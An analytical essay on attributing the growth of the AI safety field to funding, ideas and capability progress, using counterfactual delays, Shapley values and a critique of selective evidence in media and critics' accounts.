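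A delay can be converted into a number of people. Suppose that without a certain donor, the field would have reached each size two years later. The headcount grew from about 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or 40% a year. The delayed field in 2025 would be as big as the real one was in 2023, which is about 560 people if growth was steady. The donor can therefore take credit for 540 of the 1,100 people, nearly half the field. It is equally correct to say that the donor gave the field a two-year head start, but people who want to praise the donor will cite the headcount.

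The share depends heavily on how fast the field was growing. With annual growth *g* and a delay of *d* years, the missing share is

1 − 1/(1 + g)^d

If the field grows 40% a year, a two-year delay makes it 49% smaller at any given time, while at 10% growth the delay makes it only 17% smaller. If the field eventually stops growing, the delayed field catches up and the gap falls to zero. Even then, in a field that levels off at 5,000 people, starting two years earlier adds 10,000 person-years of research over the whole period.

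For AI safety, when the work is done may matter more than how much is done in total, because research is most useful if it comes before the systems it is meant to make safe. At any given date, a field running two years late would lack the real field's last two years of work. At the date of the 2025 headcount, that is about 1,600 person-years, roughly half of all the work done until then if growth had always been steady.

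Suppose the donor also funded an AI company, which brought AI forward by one year. Without the donor, the field is two years behind, but it has an extra year before AI reaches the same level. The real head start is therefore one year, and the gain falls from 1,600 person-years to about 930. If the donor sped up AI by two years, the gain disappears, and with any larger speedup, safety research has less time than it would have had without the donor. The disagreement between "weeks" and "years" matters so much because a foundation that brought the field forward by two years and AI by only two weeks would keep nearly all of the gain.

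The hard part is estimating the delay, and the best method is to find what would have replaced the missing cause, and when. If Open Philanthropy had stayed out in 2016, Tallinn could have replaced some of its grants within months. The next donor on a similar scale was Bankman-Fried's fund in 2022, and the British government's £100 million came in 2023. The delay would then be less than a year for a small, well-connected project and six or seven years for anything that needed tens of millions of dollars, so it makes little sense to use one figure for both.

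Some delays also do permanent damage. Anthropic's founders had been talking about AI risk with Karnofsky and others for years before they left OpenAI. If the AI safety community had not formed until 2022, the founders might have started an ordinary AI company or stayed at OpenAI. Safety researchers who started later could eventually have published the same papers, but they would have had to persuade companies whose leaders had already made up their minds.

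## Dividing credit among causes that worked together

An analyst can see how much of AI safety's growth depended on one cause by imagining history without it. The analyst could do this for ideas, money and capability progress, and report each result as a share of the total growth. But if the causes worked together, the shares can easily add up to more than 100%, and better evidence about AI safety would not fix that.

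### What makes something a cause

In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie imagined a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not enough to start the fire, which also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. It wasn't necessary either, because an overturned oil stove could have set the house alight. But the flammable material and the missing sprinkler would not have started a fire without it or some other trigger. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". It was a needed part of one set of conditions that was enough to cause the fire, though other sets would also have been enough.

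In symbols, the fire happens exactly when

(A and X) or Y

where A is the short circuit, X is the rest of its set, and Y stands for all the other sets that would have been enough. Experts who say that A caused the fire usually also mean that X was present and Y was not.

Musk's $10 million was an INUS condition of the 37 projects that the Future of Life Institute funded in 2015. The programme could not have gone ahead without the money, but it also needed researchers willing to apply and an institute to choose among them. Another donor or a government could have paid for a similar programme. The researchers' willingness to apply was also an INUS condition, so it is equally true that their willingness caused the projects. Mackie's definition gives no way to decide which part of a set of conditions deserves more credit.

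The cause that people single out often depends on which cases they compare. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give the example of fowl whose legs turn yellow only if the birds have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds sees only one breed turn yellow and concludes that the cause is genetic. Another farmer keeps only that breed, feeds some of the birds white corn, and concludes that the cause is diet. Both have observed correctly, and there is no sensible way to say what percentage of the yellow comes from genes.

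In histories of AI safety, the cause that stands out also depends on the comparison. Someone who compares 2010 with 2023 will notice capability progress, because the main arguments existed in both years. But nearly all AI researchers in 2023 had seen ChatGPT, so capability progress cannot explain why only some of them moved into safety, while having heard the arguments earlier or being offered a funded place might.

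### Shares that add up to too much

Causes interact when the effect of one depends on whether another is present. Deep learning's success drew Krueger into the field because he already thought that machines might replace people. He would not have changed careers if either the ideas or the capability progress had been missing.

Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, show how causes that work together affect totals. In their illustration, 35 of 1,000 smokers who also work with asbestos develop lung cancer. One would have developed it anyway, 4 because of asbestos alone, 9 because of smoking alone, and 21 only because of the two together. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases, and removing asbestos would prevent 25. These figures add up to 55, more than the 35 cases that occurred, because both include the 21 joint cases.

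In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was due to exposures at work. Some critics added up the shares due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland reject this argument because one case of cancer can have several causes, so the shares can add up to any total. *The causal pie model* describes a lamp that needs five things to work, such as a bulb and a power source, as having "500% causality". It would be the same mistake to argue that because capability progress explains 80% of AI safety's growth, money can explain at most 20%.

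### Shares that add up to too little

Overdetermination has the opposite result. Mackie borrows the case of a barn full of straw that lightning strikes just as a tramp drops a lit cigarette in the same place. Either was enough to start the fire, so removing one changes nothing, and neither gets any credit. In spring 2023 the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction all came within ten weeks. Any one of them would probably have put AI scientists' fears in the newspapers by June. An analyst who removed them one at a time would conclude that none mattered, so it is worth removing likely substitutes together as well.

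The case is different when a substitute was available but never acted. In another of Mackie's examples, Smith and Jones commit a crime for a gang whose leader would have sent other members if they had not gone. Smith and Jones still caused the crime. Similarly, other donors might have funded some of the research that Open Philanthropy supported in 2015, but Open Philanthropy's grants still paid for the work. If the work would have happened anyway, the donor made less difference, but it does not follow that the donor's money caused nothing.

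### Triggers and standing conditions

A trigger is an event that sets off an effect, and a standing condition is something already in place that lets the trigger work. People tend to call the switch the cause of a light coming on, although the light also needs wiring, power and a bulb. Rothman and Greenland explain that the switch is usually the last thing to change, while nobody thinks about the wiring once it is in place. Dretske (2004) makes a similar distinction in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*. Moving a mouse triggers the cursor to move, but hardware and programming are the reason moving the mouse has that effect.

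ChatGPT was probably a trigger for much of the growth after 2022. The conditions already in place included the arguments about catastrophe, and the organisations and training programmes that donors had paid for. In 2014, by contrast, Bostrom's book triggered a public discussion after two years of striking deep learning results. A few months later, Musk's gift triggered nearly 300 applications, many presumably from people who were already interested. Ideas, money and capability progress have each been a trigger at some point, and coming last did not make a cause the most important.

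Which causes people treat as background also depends on what seems normal to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* traces this view to H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's work on causation in the law. A researcher who joined the field in 2023 may take salaried jobs at safety organisations for granted, while someone who looked for a safety job in 2010 is more likely to remember that somebody had to fund those organisations.

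### One history, several divisions of credit

Suppose ideas (I), money (M) and capability progress (C) together bring 100 researchers into AI safety. The table gives an invented figure for every combination of the three. The last column shows how many researchers each combination adds beyond what its parts bring in. For example, ideas alone bring in 5 and capability progress alone brings in 20, but together they bring in 60, so the pair adds 35.

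| Causes present | Researchers gained | Added by this combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| I | 5 | 5 |
| M | 0 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 20 |
| I and M | 15 | 10 |
| I and C | 60 | 35 |
| M and C | 30 | 10 |
| I, M and C | 100 | 20 |

The three causes acting alone account for only 25 researchers. The other 75 were added by causes working together, so any dispute about credit is about how to divide those 75.

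Removing ideas from the full set of causes leaves 30 of the 100 researchers, a loss of 70. Removing money loses 40, and removing capability progress loses 85. Someone who favours any one of the three explanations can therefore truthfully claim a large share, but the losses add up to 195 because they include the 55 researchers added by pairs of causes twice and the 20 added by all three causes three times.

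Another method credits each cause with the growth that follows its arrival. If ideas come first, then money, then capability progress, they get 5, 10 and 85. If capability progress comes first, then ideas, then money, capability progress gets only 20, while ideas and money get 40 each. Money's credit quadruples, although the field's final size and every figure in the table stay the same. The shares add up to 100, but the method gives all the extra growth from a combination to whichever cause completed it, so it favours triggers over conditions that were already in place.

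The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them.

| Order of arrival | I | M | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, M, C | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| I, C, M | 5 | 40 | 55 |
| M, I, C | 15 | 0 | 85 |
| M, C, I | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| C, I, M | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| C, M, I | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Average | 34.2 | 16.7 | 49.2 |

Ideas therefore get about 34 of the 100 researchers, money 17 and capability progress 49. With more causes, it is quicker to group the orders in which the same causes come before the one in question. If there are *n* causes, a particular set of *s* of them comes before it, and all the rest after, in a fraction

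s!(n − s − 1)!/n!

of the orders. For money, the fractions are 1/3 with nothing before it, 1/6 with only ideas, 1/6 with only capability progress and 1/3 with both. Its share is 0/3 + 10/6 + 10/6 + 40/3, which is again 16.7.

*Shapley Revisited* (2025) proves that only one rule for dividing credit satisfies four conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Two causes that always make the same difference must get the same share, and a cause that never makes a difference must get nothing. Finally, if the analyst divides credit for technical researchers and policy researchers separately, each cause's two shares must add up to its share for the whole field.

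The Shapley value takes whatever a combination adds and splits it equally among its members. Ideas get the 5 they add alone, half of the 10 they add with money, half of the 35 they add with capability progress, and a third of the 20 that all three add together. An equal split is fair, but nothing in the history of AI safety shows that it is correct. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, agrees with the statistician Oscar Kempthorne that dividing an effect among joint causes is meaningless. That seems too harsh if people only want an agreed way to share credit, but it is a reasonable warning to anyone who reads "34% due to ideas" as a fact about the past.

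### When one cause produces another

These shares depend on the assumption that money could be present or absent whatever happened to AI. But if capability progress produced all the money, money was a mediator, a step through which capability progress had part of its effect, and no longer counts as a separate cause. Ideas alone still bring in 5 researchers. Capability progress now always brings money with it, so it brings in 30 researchers without ideas and all 100 with them.

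Only two orders are left. Ideas add 5 if they come first and 70 if they come second, an average of 37.5. Capability progress adds 30 if it comes first and 95 if it comes second, an average of 62.5. Money no longer gets a share, although it pays the same salaries as before and the field would still lose 40 researchers if donors stopped giving.

An analyst could also decide that ideas produced the money, or that donors needed both ideas and capability progress before they would give.

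| Where the money came from | I | M | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither of the other causes | 34.2 | 16.7 | 49.2 |
| Capability progress | 37.5 | none | 62.5 |
| Ideas | 47.5 | none | 52.5 |
| Both together | 42.5 | none | 57.5 |

None of these assumptions fits every donor. Tallinn was convinced before deep learning succeeded, so his early gifts are closest to the third row. In Karnofsky's account of why AI became a major priority in 2016, the arguments and recent progress both mattered, which fits the last row better. To get one set of shares for the whole field, an analyst would first have to divide the money by donor, and perhaps by year.

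### Shapley shares in philanthropy

A foundation, a training programme and a university might each claim credit for the same new researcher, because that person would not have joined the field without all three. If they publish these claims separately, readers will count one researcher three times. Shapley shares prevent this, which is one reason some effective altruists prefer them.

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) argues that these values can also improve decisions. He imagines twenty people who can either work together on a project worth 100 that needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10. If each person tries to maximise the difference they make individually, they will all choose the joint project, because each can claim the full 100. The world then gets 100 instead of 200. Each person's Shapley share of the joint project is only 5, so people who went by their shares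 would choose the separate projects.

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* applies the same reasoning to charities that give out malaria bed nets. Donors say they saved a life for $5,000, but other people collected the malaria data, paid for distribution and handed out the nets, and families had to use them. Donors who count only the difference their own money makes may also start to see other funders as competitors. AI safety donors could make the same mistake with universities and governments.

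One objection to Shapley shares is that their inputs are guesses. The example needs eight figures, one for each combination of causes, but history directly gives only the figure for all three together. We can roughly estimate the effect of ideas with very little money from the years before 2012. Nobody has observed ideas and capability progress without donors, which the example assumes would bring in 60 researchers. If the true figure were 80, money's share would fall from 17 to 10, and if it were 40, the share would rise to 23. Splitting the three causes into ten would require 1,024 figures.

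The result also depends on how the analyst groups the causes. In Sempere's example, a charity's reminders persuade 500,000 more people to use a government vaccination programme. The charity gets half the credit, or 250,000 vaccinations, if the government counts as one body, but only one eleventh, or about 45,000, if it counts as ten bodies that are all needed. In the AI safety example, an analyst could split ideas into an argument and a respected person who endorses it, and treat both as necessary for ideas to have any effect. The two parts then get 45 between them instead of 34, and capability progress falls from 49 to about 42. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) suggests that such numbers may be useful only for ranking causes, but here the regrouping also moves ideas above capability progress in the ranking.

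Defining a cause more broadly has a similar effect on the shares found by removal. Levine points out that if being over 15 were called a risk factor for breast cancer, 100% of cases could be attributed to it. If "ideas" includes every thought anyone has had about the dangers of AI, removing ideas likewise removes the whole field.

Shapley shares can give credit to a donor who gave nothing. In another of Sempere's examples, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on nets. If it had not, Britain's aid department would have spent $500,000 on them, which it could not use for anything else. Sempere's calculation credits the department with $250,000 of the nets, although it paid for none. That may be a useful correction for the foundation, which made less difference than its spending suggests. But it would be a strange way to write history, because a historian would not blame the rest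 of the gang for a quarter of the crime that Smith and Jones committed.

A donor cannot use a fair division of credit to predict what the next grant will do. A commenter on *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism* objected that Shapley values give the wrong answer when other people's decisions are already fixed. Suppose that nineteen of Sempere's twenty people have irrevocably joined the shared project. The last person can now add 100 by joining or 10 by working alone, and so should join, but a naive calculation still gives them a share of only 5. The usual fix is to treat settled decisions as background and divide credit only among people who are still choosing. The post's author replied that a large funder can seldom treat others' decisions as settled, because they will adjust their next grants in response to what it does.

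Even when no team has committed yet, a positive Shapley share is not enough reason to join. The same commenter imagined three teams that could attempt a project worth 8. Each would spend 2 and have an independent 50% chance of success. The expected gain after costs is 2 with one or two teams. With three, it falls to 1, but each team's Shapley share is still positive, at one third. If every team joins because its share is positive, the third will waste money.

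In the AI safety example, the figure of 17 researchers credited to money is likewise an average over everything money paid for, including the first salaries in a field that hardly existed. A grant made in 2026 might pay for another year of a training programme that has hundreds of good applicants but too few mentors. Such a grant could add almost no researchers, however much of the field's past growth was due to money.

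## Recognising selective evidence

Most people who write about AI safety's growth are attacking or defending the field rather than trying to divide the credit fairly, and they choose their evidence accordingly. They rarely need to say anything false. Evidence is selective when every statement is accurate but a reader who also knew the omitted facts would reach a different conclusion, so checking each statement separately won't reveal the problem.

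### The case for money

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has done more than any other critic to trace the field's funding. In *2023*, published in Techdirt in December of that year, she added up public grant records and found that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014, most of it from Open Philanthropy. Her total excludes grants for nearer concerns such as privacy and jobs. She also linked donors to both of 2023's famous statements on AI. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement on extinction, got over 90% of its funds from Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, got nearly 90% of its funds from Musk.

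She later raised her totals. In a post preserved in *Test Information Space*, a public collection of bookmarks, she explains that two summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had both left out $665 million held by the Future of Life Institute, and that the real totals were nearer $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The $665 million was a gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum. Adding it to a list of grants mixes money received with money spent, and some of it may go to the institute's work on nuclear weapons. Musk's 90% must also come from a calculation that ignores the gift.

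Weiss-Blatt's records support her view that the organised part of the field is "top down", and some of the field's supporters agree. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes AI safety as having traditionally "excluded the public by design". But the records can't show how large the field would have been without the grants, and her own timeline of the 2023 panic suggests other causes. It begins in June 2022, when a Google engineer claimed that a chatbot was sentient, and its turning point is a New York Times columnist's disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot the following February. Neither event was the work of an AI safety group, although Open Philanthropy had helped to fund OpenAI, whose model the Bing chatbot used.

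In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, took the argument further by blaming Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires, according to the Fortune journalist Eva Roytburg (2025) in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 has the same two figures, but it also shows 40% in Canada, 36% in the Netherlands and a four-point rise in American optimism since 2022. Even if propaganda in Washington explains the American figure, the Dutch figure needs another explanation. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, also told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the billionaires' main concerns.

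The evidence that money can buy attention is better. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) compared views of videos from ControlAI, a campaign group. Everything on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views, while one paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million. But the newspaper describes this as a change of strategy, after a decade in which donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elite institutions. That earlier spending fits Weiss-Blatt's account much better than Sacks's.

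That spending is easiest to see in Washington. In late 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico began a series on policy advisers whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy and its allies. The facts are not in dispute. Open Philanthropy itself announced the first 15 fellows, who went to federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks to work on AI or biosecurity. The Chronicle of Philanthropy names the foundation as the first funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs similar placements.

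It is harder to show what the fellows changed. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper for the Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) point to a fellow who joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI, and they treat this as a direct channel of influence. But Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019. A fellow who wanted to work on AI had good reason to choose a senator who already did, so Heinrich's existing interest may explain the placement. To measure influence, a reporter could compare the bills and questions from offices that hosted fellows with those from offices that applied for a fellow but didn't get one.

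The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* has the same problem. It reports that a donor-funded centre pays the salaries of journalists at Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian and elsewhere. Readers deserve to know this, but showing that the money shaped the coverage would require comparing those journalists' stories with their colleagues' at the same outlets.

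Connections also become less informative the further they are traced. In autumn 2026 The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION* alleged a premeditated campaign behind the July letter from AI company employees, which Page Hedley's nonprofit had helped to organise. Its evidence includes his time as a director of Longview Philanthropy "from 2024 to 2025" and the $17.9 million that Longview received from the FTX fund. That fund collapsed in November 2022, more than a year before he became a director of Longview. Even if both facts are true, they are not evidence about the letter.

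### The case for ideas

The field's own histories tend to begin with a text or a thinker, partly because texts survive and have dates. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at an effective altruism conference, makes the boldest claim for the thinkers: "Without those pioneers... nobody would still today take this issue very seriously". New Humanist's *A dangerous calculation*, a hostile account, also puts ideas first, describing philosophies "born in elite British universities" that Silicon Valley billionaires then supercharged.

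Histories of this kind contain little about people who read the same texts and did nothing, or about ideas that nobody took up. Brandes's claim about "nobody" also has to hold for Hinton, who became alarmed in 2023 partly through his own research.

Dylan Matthews's testimony is some of the most interesting because he used to be a critic. In 2015, as a journalist at Vox, he attended an effective altruism conference whose main panel included Bostrom, Russell and Musk. He wrote that a movement capable of helping the world's poorest people was getting distracted by a technology that didn't exist. In 2026 he wrote that he had been obviously wrong. Chris Olah, whom he met at the conference, had since more or less founded one branch of interpretability. Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal, had founded Redwood Research. Amanda Askell, then a philosophy student, had become responsible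 for the personality of Anthropic's Claude. Matthews now has much more trust in the people who predicted all this.

He also discloses that he now works for Coefficient Giving, the field's main donor. His admission of error supports a judgement on which his employer has staked hundreds of millions of dollars, so it may not deserve the extra weight that such admissions usually get because people don't enjoy making them. His published work could show whether he changed his mind before he took the job, in which case the job can't explain the change.

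His choice of examples matters more than his employer. He names three people who became influential and says he doesn't remember everyone he met. Some of the others may have made equally bold bets that failed. To his credit, he mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose predictions often went badly wrong. His admission is also mostly about whether these people were right that AI would become hugely important. They could have been right about that and still have had little to do with the field's growth.

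### The case that concern would have come anyway

A commenter on Matthews's essay argued that the Pope and the United Nations might have issued the same warnings anyway once language models became impressive, because films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had already spread the idea of dangerous machines. The commenter also argued that companies would have paid for interpretability because customers don't want a system that nobody understands. The commenter added that Australia's government didn't seem to be following the movement's arguments, since it mostly talked about deepfake pornography and jobs when it discussed an AI safety institute.

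The commenter was more open than most advocates, admitting to knowing little about the field and to not wanting to have been wrong about it. But the examples favour the conclusion. We would expect papal statements and product research even without a safety movement. It is much harder to explain without one why people researched whether a model might deceive its makers before any model could. *The Terminator* came out in 1984 and didn't inspire a research field in the next thirty years. Its machines also make war on people, whereas Bostrom's argument requires only a capable system with the wrong goal.

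Another participant replied that the movement had produced better-staffed safety institutes, outside evaluators and training programmes, often because people accepted lower pay. The participant conceded that some of this would have happened anyway, but later. The commenter had asked whether any of these things made AI safer, while the reply listed what the movement had built, so the two were judging the movement by different outcomes.

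Public attention has not simply followed capability either. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how people moved on from talk of extinction after 2023 and began using AI to plan birthday parties. AI improved enormously in those years, and attention later returned. Fortune (2026) reports that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon of Anthropic passed 100 million views within days in September, while a nearly identical post by Jan Leike of OpenAI drew 6.1 million in May 2024. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, got about 1 million in 48 hours.

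Someone who credits capability progress can point out that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between Sharma's post and Coxon's. That explanation is reasonable, but it credits a frightening event rather than capability progress in general, and benchmark scores rose throughout the quiet years too. The result also depends on which posts are compared. Coxon's post did 16 times as well as Leike's and 100 times as well as Sharma's, but the larger figure relies on a count that stopped after two days.

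Some critics combine the explanations. Fast Company Middle East says ChatGPT's arrival "set the stage" for effective altruists to convince the world of the danger. In that account, progress made people anxious and the movement influenced which dangers they worried about.

### Do companies promote the fear?

A different accusation is that AI companies spread talk of extinction for their own benefit. It does not fit neatly under any of the three explanations, since company spending is not philanthropy.

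In the newsletter article *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), who heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, contrasts AI companies with cigarette makers, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, claim that their products might wipe out civilisation, which makes present harms look small and makes the executives seem like the only people able to manage the danger. Loi and colleagues had earlier argued, more carefully, that a distant catastrophe costs a company nothing in the near term, and that profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. The AI Now Institute adds that predictions of human-level AI are central to the companies' pitch to investors. From the political right, The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* accuses Amodei of wanting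 rules so expensive that smaller competitors can't afford them.

If fear of extinction serves big technology companies, their leaders should be spreading it. The journalist Garrison Lovely checked their statements in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (2024) and found that Musk was the only current leader of such a company to call AI an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI. Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, compared AI to a microwave oven. In 2014, Mark Zuckerberg, worried that Musk's warnings would alarm lawmakers, invited him to a meeting to ask him to tone them down.

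Lovely also found that the founders who did warn of extinction became more optimistic as their companies grew. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His September 2024 essay on the future of AI didn't mention extinction. When California proposed binding safety rules that year, Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed them.

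This is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that OpenAI and Anthropic benefit, because a company selling the most advanced model has different interests from one selling chips or cloud storage. One of Lovely's readers suggested that companies can play both sides, and noted that Microsoft gained from arguments for open models through its subsidiary GitHub and from arguments against them through OpenAI. Another reader quoted Nadella from February 2023 saying that runaway AI, if it happened, would be "a real problem". Nadella had made both statements within five months, so a writer could quote either one.

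Lovely's evidence also stops in 2024. In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing AI development and Altman endorsed him, so the founders' tone has changed again. *The Dossier* treats this as proof of a plot. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that companies pushing fear as marketing would not discourage their staff from discussing it, and that worried employees would not keep resigning so they can speak. But companies may discourage staff from discussing any sensitive subject, even one their chief executives give speeches about. The resignations are better evidence that the employees are sincere than that their employers are.

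### One set of facts, three histories

Each of the following histories is made only of statements that the evidence supports.

*Money.* In 2014 two organisations did almost all AI safety work, with a combined $1.75 million. Musk gave $10 million in January 2015. Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority in 2016 and had granted $330 million by 2023. In 2025 about 1,100 people worked in the field, many of them at organisations that depended on grants.

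*Ideas.* Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000, when AI impressed few people and no large foundation was interested. Bostrom's 2014 book brought the arguments to a wide audience, and Karnofsky called its publication and reception his most dramatic update. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a warning about a danger that Bostrom had described nine years earlier.

*Capability progress.* The arguments had been in print for years, but in 2022 the three largest machine learning conferences accepted only 48 safety papers. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Bengio changed his mind within months, and those conferences accepted 744 safety papers in 2025. By 2026 only 16% of safety papers showed backing from the field's own donors and organisations.

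Each of these paragraphs puts events in order and leaves readers to infer the causes, without using the word "caused". The differences between them come from a few choices that recur throughout this debate.

| Choice | Money | Ideas | Capability progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | Just before the first large gifts | 2000 or earlier | 2012 or 2022 |
| Measure | Spending and paid staff | Influential texts and vocabulary | Conference papers |
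| Comparison | Before and after the grants | People who met the arguments and people who didn't | Before and after ChatGPT |
| Witnesses | Grant records | Founders and early readers | Senior scientists who changed their minds |
| Assumed alternative | No other donor appears | Nobody else makes the argument | Alarm comes without earlier groundwork |

Moving the starting date can even make an author's evidence count against her own argument. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, Weiss-Blatt recalls that many people saw the movement's turn to AI in 2016 as a drift away from its original mission, but her title implies that the turn was planned. A history that begins in 2016 shows donors reacting after deep learning had succeeded. If she is right that the interest in AI existed earlier, the case for ideas gets stronger, because the donors' concern came before most of the progress.

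Choosing which people to cite can be just as effective. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, objected that a documentary with a wide range of experts showed the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Yudkowsky, "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". Yudkowsky did write one, but he also spent two decades working on AI risk, and someone on the other side could as easily pair Hinton with a venture capitalist. The Daily Wire dismissed Coxon as a junior employee who had only just joined Anthropic. His short stay is a fair reason to doubt how much he knew about the company, but it is weak evidence about how many of his colleagues share his view.

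### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

Many readers will take an account of how fear of AI spread as a verdict on whether the fear is justified. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy when someone judges a belief by its origin even though the origin has no bearing on its truth. The chemist August Kekulé said the idea of benzene's ring structure came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. Chemists accept the ring because of later evidence, and the daydream makes it neither more nor less likely. Adelstein applied the same point to Sacks when he told Roytburg that some wealthy people's agreement about a serious risk "isn't an argument against it".

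The fallacy works in the other direction too. If capability progress frightened Hinton without anyone paying him, he is sincere but could still be wrong.

The origins of a belief matter when it rests on testimony. Most people can't assess the technical arguments and have to rely on how many experts agree, and funding can change how much that agreement tells them. Suppose there are 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 40% will be worried if the danger is large and 10% if it is small. Two researchers picked at random are about 16 times (0.4² / 0.1²) as likely to both be worried if the danger is large, so their agreement is strong evidence. Now suppose that a donor hires 50 researchers and picks only worried ones. At least 100 are worried in either case, so the donor can find 50 who agree whether the danger is large or small. Their agreement is therefore no evidence about the size of the danger, even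 if all of them are honest and formed their views before being hired.

A reader should therefore give more weight to the views of people no donor selected. This makes the surveys of conference authors useful, though most of those invited did not reply. For individuals, a reader can check whether they expressed concern before they received funding. Bengio signed the pause letter in 2023, two years before the launch of his nonprofit LawZero, which has taken money from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn.

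Donors can also influence which disagreements become public. An Open Philanthropy manager has written that the foundation funded hundreds of people who disagreed with basic premises of its work on catastrophic risk, including some who doubted that AI posed such a risk. A critic accepted that the foundation worked with its critics but guessed that a group could still lose its grant for publicly attacking Moskovitz. If so, some doubts about the donors' approach stay private, and the field looks more united than it is. Funding doesn't change the strength of arguments that readers can check for themselves, such as proofs or repeatable experiments.

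### Who pays the critics?

Critics have incentives too. Sacks is a venture capitalist whose industry would gain from light regulation. He disputed a New York Times report on his business conflicts, and Gizmodo quoted other technology investors, including Marc Andreessen, defending him. Weiss-Blatt has written on AI "technopanic" for the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology. AlgorithmWatch works on present harms, and the complaint by Loi and colleagues that longtermists receive "outsized resources" is partly one set of nonprofits objecting to another. Transformer, whose remark about excluding the public supports the critics, belongs to the donor-funded journalism centre that the Washington Examiner criticised.

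In *Searching for Relevance, Cash, and the Means to Control All*, Wojick argues that AI safety groups raise the alarm because alarm brings in donations: "The bigger the scare the more money you can get." He is an adviser to CFACT, a campaign group that asks its supporters for donations while warning them about environmental regulation. His argument applies equally to CFACT and the AI safety groups, so it is no reason to believe one over the other. Wojick also repeats a figure of "almost half a billion dollars", which is Coefficient Giving's funding for 36 groups. Weiss-Blatt counted half a billion dollars in 2023, but from several funders. A reader who saw both figures might easily take them for one confirmed number.

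These critics' incentives are a reason to look harder for what they have left out, but rejecting their arguments because of who they work for would be another genetic fallacy. Sacks's polling argument fails because of Canada and the Netherlands, and it would still fail if he had no investments.

### Questions for a published claim

A reader can test most claims about what built concern about AI with six questions:

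1. What exactly grew, and how did the author measure it?
2. When does the story begin, and what had already happened?
3. What is the comparison, and is there a fairer one?
4. Whose testimony appears, and whose is missing?
5. What does the author assume would have happened otherwise?
6. Would the evidence look different if the claim were false?

Kayser-Bril's article is short enough to use as an example. He claims that AI executives made extinction risk prominent in 2023 to distract politicians from present harms and avoid regulation.

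In his account, the growth was in official attention. He notes that American documents from 2016 and European ones from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks, and that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke of extinction in September 2023. This is a reasonable measure of official attention, though it consists of only a few examples. It doesn't measure the number of safety researchers, which could have grown even if official attention had not.

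The starting date causes more trouble. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House published in October 2016, described a scenario in which superintelligent machines leave humanity extinct, but concluded that such concerns should have little effect on current policy. Officials had therefore already heard the idea and set it aside, so a historian has to explain why they took it seriously in 2023.

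Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with tobacco and nuclear companies, which played down their dangers. A better comparison would be between AI companies that talked about extinction and those that didn't, since both faced the same proposed European law. Meta and Microsoft had as much to fear from that law as OpenAI did, but their chiefs dismissed the danger of extinction.

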